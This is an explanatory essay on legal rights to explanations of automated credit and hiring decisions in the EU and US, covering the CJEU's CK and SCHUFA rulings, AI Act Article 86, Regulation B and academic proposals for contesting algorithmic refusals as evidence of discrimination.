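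The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

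The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule. CK then had to go to court again to have that ruling enforced. In February 2022 the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025.

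The Court held that the firm must explain, in a form CK can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to produce her credit profile. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so a lender could not satisfy the Court by disclosing the 941 weights of Wachter and colleagues' small neural network. The firm could, however, tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

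Two weeks later Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about the judgment to the trade association for financial firms. The authority concluded that the standard is now high and that a general description of how credit scoring works will probably not be enough, because the information has to concern the individual's own case. It also warned that it can fine firms that don't comply.

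Firms often object that their formula is a trade secret. Under the judgment, a firm that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. The Court also found an Austrian provision on trade secrets incompatible with EU law. The disclosure procedure matters for discrimination because the authority or court may see a rule that the firm would have kept from the applicant. But it must decide how much the applicant is entitled to know, not whether the rule discriminates.

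### Whose decision it was

Credit agencies used to answer requests like CK's by saying that they only calculated a score and that the bank or phone company made the decision. The bank could reply that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide how to treat the person. The ruling may matter beyond lending. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an official reviewed every high-scoring claim, so Amnesty International concluded in 2021 that parents under suspicion had no right to information about the model. Since the officials had little information except the score, those parents might now argue that the score was itself an automated decision.

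A person seeking an explanation would still have to prove that a decision had taken place. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The data protection authority and a lower court both held that the agency owed him an explanation. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's judgment because nobody had established that the company had made such a decision about him, and the mere possibility was not enough.

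More than five years after his request, the man was still waiting. The rule is understandable, since a right to have a decision explained requires a decision. But somebody who suspects discrimination often does not know which company used her score or how. People also can't use this right to check a scoring system before it harms them, which leaves that job to regulators.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

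The EU has added two more rights to an explanation. One, in Article 86 of its AI Act, covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when the decision is not fully automated.

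Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives a right to an explanation. A 2023 directive gives that right to applicants for consumer loans. A lender that assesses an applicant automatically must give her a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision.

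| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about an automated decision, and a way to contest it | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role and the decision's main elements | Formally in force since August 2026, but with doubtful effect |
| AI Act, main requirements for high-risk systems | Among other things, systems that the organisations using them can interpret | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses |
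| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18 | An explanation of the creditworthiness assessment | Member states have to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An explanation of consequential decisions | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the affected uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not postpone it, so it has presumably applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August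 2026.

But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that there are no high-risk systems yet. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a private employer could keep using a 2027 CV-screening system indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until a court settles these points, a rejected job applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

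The amendment also contains two provisions that may help more with discrimination than Article 86 does. Under the first, organisations that use AI systems, not only those that build high-risk ones, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one excuse for not comparing groups, although it does not require anyone to compare them. The second lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documents that the AI Act requires companies to keep. They may find few such documents before December 2027, because most of the documentation duties have been postponed.

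### From an explanation to a discrimination claim

Suppose the invented lender follows the *CK* judgment carefully. It tells the refused applicant that it used her income and district, and that she would have got the loan with an income of 50 thousand or an address outside D. She now knows that the district rule exists, which most of the explanations discussed so far would not guarantee. To show indirect discrimination, she also needs to know the racial make-up of D, but the lender only has to tell her about her own data.

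The letter and figures on who lives in D could be enough for her to shift the burden of proof to the lender, which would then have to justify its rule.

The lack of an explanation can also help a person challenge discrimination. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss whose employees could not tell why they earned what they did. It held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In 2012 the Court ruled on a claim by Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected for a job. She had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but a court could consider its refusal to tell her anything a possible sign of discrimination.

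A company that sends a polite and accurate letter avoids looking secretive, so the letter may help the company's defence more than the applicant's claim, especially if it mentions income and leaves out the district. The *CK* judgment did not settle which changes to a person's data the company has to mention.

Górski warns that such explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they meet the formal requirements but give people nothing they can use. They may even calm people who have good reason to complain. The Dublin experiment with imagined court rulings could not rule this out.

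He proposes requiring a legal justification as well as a technical account. This would be useful in lending, because the consumer credit directive limits the lender's assessment to relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The refused applicant could ask which of these categories her district falls under. If the lender had no good answer, she might get the decision reviewed without having to prove anything about race.

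### Getting a decision reversed

An applicant seeking recourse accepts that the lender assessed her correctly and wants to know what to change before she applies again, while an applicant contesting the decision thinks the lender made a mistake or broke the law.

The strongest argument that standard explanations do little for contestation comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They judge a lender by its own standards. Suppose it wants to lend to anybody whose chance of repaying is above a threshold *τ*. Let *p*(*x*) be the true chance for people with characteristics *x*, and *p̂*(*x*) the model's estimate. A refusal is mistaken if

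$$p(x) > \tau \quad\text{but}\quad \hat{p}(x) \le \tau$$

The applicant can't observe *p*, so she has to rely on common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of common-sense rule and pair each with the explanation most likely to reveal a conflict with it.

A counterfactual showing that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Even if the two applicants should get the same decision, the lender's mistake may be that it would approve the other one. Sometimes similar people should get different decisions. An applicant of 17 and one of 18 are very similar, but only the older one can legally sign a loan agreement.

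A change that makes a loan easier to repay should not hurt an applicant's chances, but LIME might report that asking for a larger loan improves them. If the LIME formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for somebody with similar characteristics. Even so, every decision could be right. If the model puts one person's chance of repaying at 35% when it is really 30%, and the threshold for approval is 80%, that person is rejected with or without the error.

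An applicant may think that her high salary is reason enough to grant her the loan. An anchor is a rule that nearly always produces the same decision for people like her, and in her case it might be that anyone with her debts is refused. Suppose this anchor has exceptions in at most 5% of nearby cases. If more than 5% of those cases combine her kind of salary with her kind of debts, the lender must be refusing at least one person, not necessarily her, whose salary should be enough by her reasoning.

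In each case, the explanation shows at most that the model makes an error on some application similar to the applicant's. Almost every model makes some errors, so a lender could accept her argument and still refuse her the loan.

The argument is convincing for complaints that a prediction was inaccurate, but it does not apply to complaints of direct discrimination. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an employer's software would have accepted an applicant if she had been white and otherwise the same. Her complaint is that the two decisions differ, so it does not matter which one better predicts job performance. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical complaints aside. In practice, though, few systems use race so openly, and the invented lender's system does not.

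### Evidence that would do more

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence and argue that each can give decision-makers a reason, by their own standards, to reverse a decision.

The most technical is disagreement within what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the same data about equally well. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that the program starts with, decide which of them a lender gets, and they can disagree about particular people. If a share *a* of these models would approve an applicant, the chance that a randomly chosen one gets her case wrong is at least

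$$\min(a,\; 1-a)$$

Suppose 30 of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse. Either the approvals or the refusals must be wrong, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. A lender that sees this figure has to admit that chance played a considerable part in its decision.

This is a good reason to review the refusal, but not proof that it was mistaken. The minimum can never exceed 50%, and it describes how often models built in this way get her case wrong, without identifying which ones do. It also can't detect a bias that all the models share. If every model were trained on records in which the lender had noted late payments more strictly in district D, all 100 might refuse her, and the measure would be zero.

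However, comparing models could help with indirect discrimination in another way. If one of the 100 models is as accurate as the lender's but has a much smaller gap between racial groups, the lender would struggle to argue that its own model is necessary. A court would then be examining results for whole groups, which no single applicant's explanation contains.

Wrong data are easier to understand. If a lender has recorded an applicant's income as 40 thousand when it is 52 thousand, she can show her payslips. To find out whether the mistake affected the decision, she needs to see her file and try corrected values in the model. This would probably help many people more than a SHAP chart. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, but the applicant's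 file would always show it.

The last kind of evidence is facts that the system did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The applicant from D can produce ten years of rent receipts, which may show that she is not a typical case even if people in D default more often on average. This might be her quickest way to a loan, but it leaves the district rule in place for her neighbours. A lender that settles every well-documented complaint could keep the rule for years.

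Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the EU arguably have a right to all this evidence because the GDPR lets them contest a fully automated decision and express their point of view. This evidence goes well beyond what the Court required in *CK*. Providing it would be expensive, since lenders would have to train many models, and letting applicants query those models could expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it is questionable whether an organisation should automate its decisions if it cannot support people who want to contest them.

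### Reason for a review

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they require less evidence for a decision to count as contestable. The evidence must be strong enough to start a review, but it need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. Evidence of an error "somewhere nearby" might meet that standard, so they disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues less than it first appears.

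Huang and Grote also reject the idea that an applicant may rely only on the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer's software may rank the extra year as the smaller change. They argue that Kenji should still be able to use the counterfactual about race, because calling one change smaller is often a matter of choice and race should not have affected the decision at all.

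An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send is unlikely to volunteer one that would help an applicant show discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, and then whether anything else on his form had counted against him.

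The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or work out other people's data. But applicants who can ask only a few questions may waste them. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows her own life well but not which details the doctor needs. Like Vredenburgh, they therefore want caseworkers to help. A caseworker who has seen similar refusals would know to ask about the district first.

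For an applicant who suspects a proxy for race, this combination looks better than any single explanation. She could ask two questions and learn that moving out of D would have reversed the decision, but that a change of race alone would not have. Her caseworker could supply the census figures. Huang and Grote admit that this costs much more than an automatically generated letter, and they leave open how much a right to an explanation may cost.

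### Explanation cards

A cheaper proposal is to improve the letter itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, start with the ways in which people read too much into a counterfactual. A bank refuses a woman of 32 who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 a year more and save it for two years. In doing so she assumes three things:

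- having more than $14,000 would not hurt her;
- the advice will still hold when she is 34 and her salary has changed;
- the bank gives similar people similar advice.

None of this has to be true of a complex model, and an ordinary counterfactual may rule out nothing about such a model. A guarantee that more savings would not hurt an applicant does not change that by itself. The counterfactual becomes informative if the bank can specify a range of cases in which it stays valid, or a range of similar applicants for whom the same change would work.

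An explanation card adds these ranges in plain language. One card, made for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to put at least 100 Deutschmarks in a savings account. It says that this will work only if she doesn't open a current account, and that her housing makes no difference but changing jobs might. Similar applicants under 26½ get the same refusal and advice.

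The last line could matter to an applicant who suspects discrimination. The ordinary counterfactual covers only savings, while the card shows that age plays some part in the model. It does not show that older applicants do better, but it gives her a reason to ask whether they do. A card from the invented lender could list a three-point deduction for everyone in district D, whatever their income. The applicant would then know how the lender treats her neighbours, and would need only population figures to see whom the rule affects.

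A card can also reveal that an explanation is worthless because its range is tiny, which banks may be reluctant to disclose. Only someone with access to the model can calculate the ranges, so the bank has to produce the card and the applicant has to trust it. Bordt and von Luxburg, who helped develop the cards, had also warned with other colleagues against relying on explanations from an opponent. Nobody has shown that the cards work for real readers, a question the researchers leave to future studies. The researchers suggest that organisations could use the cards as a basis for the explanations that Article 86 requires.

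### Specific reasons in American credit law

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has a rule for credit that is much older than the European rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The rule covers both human and automated decisions, so applicants do not have to prove, as they do under the GDPR, that a computer made the decision.

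In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining its decisions. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but the duty in the Act remains. Some states and cities go further. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Colorado's law will require explanations for other important decisions.

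The reasons required by American law can be very short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived there for too short a time. The invented lender might write "income" and "place of residence". That would alert her to the district rule, but she would not learn that it took three points off her score, or be able to work out that moving would have secured the loan. The *CK* judgment requires more, since the firm has to explain how it used her data.

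But an American applicant must receive, from the start, either specific reasons or a notice that she can ask for them. CK needed several court proceedings to establish what explanation the firm owed her. For somebody deciding whether to complain about a small loan, a brief reason within weeks is probably more useful than a good one after years of litigation.

### The Apple Card

Poor explanations can also make people suspect discrimination where there is none. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Staff could not tell them why and blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his credit limit and his wife's.

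New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Its March 2021 report drew on data about nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could also cite factors such as credit history, income and debts to explain the individual decisions people had complained about. It assessed each spouse separately, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. A spouse who had only been an authorised user of the other's cards could have a thinner credit record.

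The department still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had damaged people's trust. A clear letter to Hansson's wife might have prevented much of the anger, but it could not have shown that the bank treated women fairly. The department needed the results for all applicants to determine whether it did.

The couple's suspicion of discrimination was understandable despite the finding. They had received two very different results without an explanation, and they could not see other applicants' results. An applicant who had suffered discrimination would have seen much the same.

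### If only intent counts

American applicants who find a proxy have often relied on disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. This has become harder at the federal level. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact.

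An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so private individuals can still bring disparate impact claims in both areas. States can also enforce their own laws. But a federal agency is now less likely to take up a person's case over district D.

If she has to prove intent, an accurate explanation of the district rule helps her less, because it shows what the lender did but not why. The lender can reply that it only wanted to avoid defaults, and the formula is consistent with that. An explanation would still be strong evidence if it showed that the lender knowingly used race itself. It might also help her lawyer work out what to look for, such as the emails in which somebody proposed the district rule.

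A false explanation may help a rejected applicant more than a true one. American courts have long allowed juries to infer discrimination partly from an employer's false explanation. Suppose the lender writes that it refused her because her income was too low, and she later learns that it lends to people outside D who earn half as much. The lender then has to explain the contradiction as well as the refusal. Requiring specific reasons in advance therefore helps even when the reasons reveal nothing, because the lender can't easily change them later.

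This helps less when the software learned a bias by itself. The lender's explanation software might have picked the wrong factor, and a court would then find that the lender gave a false reason without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Keeping track of challenges

CK's victory established that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain itself. Her case was about data protection, so it did not test whether a person can use an explanation to win a discrimination claim. Answering that would require following refused applicants from the explanation they receive to the outcome of their discrimination complaints.

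The EU already collects explanations of content moderation decisions on a large scale. Online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account have to state the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, whether they used automation and how the user can seek redress. They send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this database the most developed record of its kind, but cites studies that found large differences in what platforms submit.

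A similar register for credit and hiring would also need to record what happened after each refusal. The organisation would enter the explanation it gave and whether the person complained. For each complaint, the body that decided it would enter the ground, the result and the evidence that decided the result. The register should distinguish at least four kinds of evidence: the explanation itself, a mistake in the person's file, new facts about the person, and comparisons with other applicants. Otherwise a lender could cite its frequent corrections of mistyped incomes to claim that its explanations protect people from discrimination.

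Counting only successful complaints would be misleading, since people with lawyers win more often and many others never complain. Researchers would also have to examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If reviewers with full access to the lender's data found discrimination in 50 of 1,000 such refusals, but the letters had given only five of those people any sign of it, the explanations would be failing even if every complaint in court succeeded.

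Because the new laws take effect at different times, researchers could count discrimination complaints about consumer credit, and how many succeed, before and after each country applies the 2023 directive. They could then compare these figures with those for complaints about hiring, where Article 86 has had little time to take effect. Many other things will change over the same years, so a rise in successful complaints would not prove that explanations caused it. Case files in which the tribunal cited the explanation as its reason for finding discrimination would be much better evidence.
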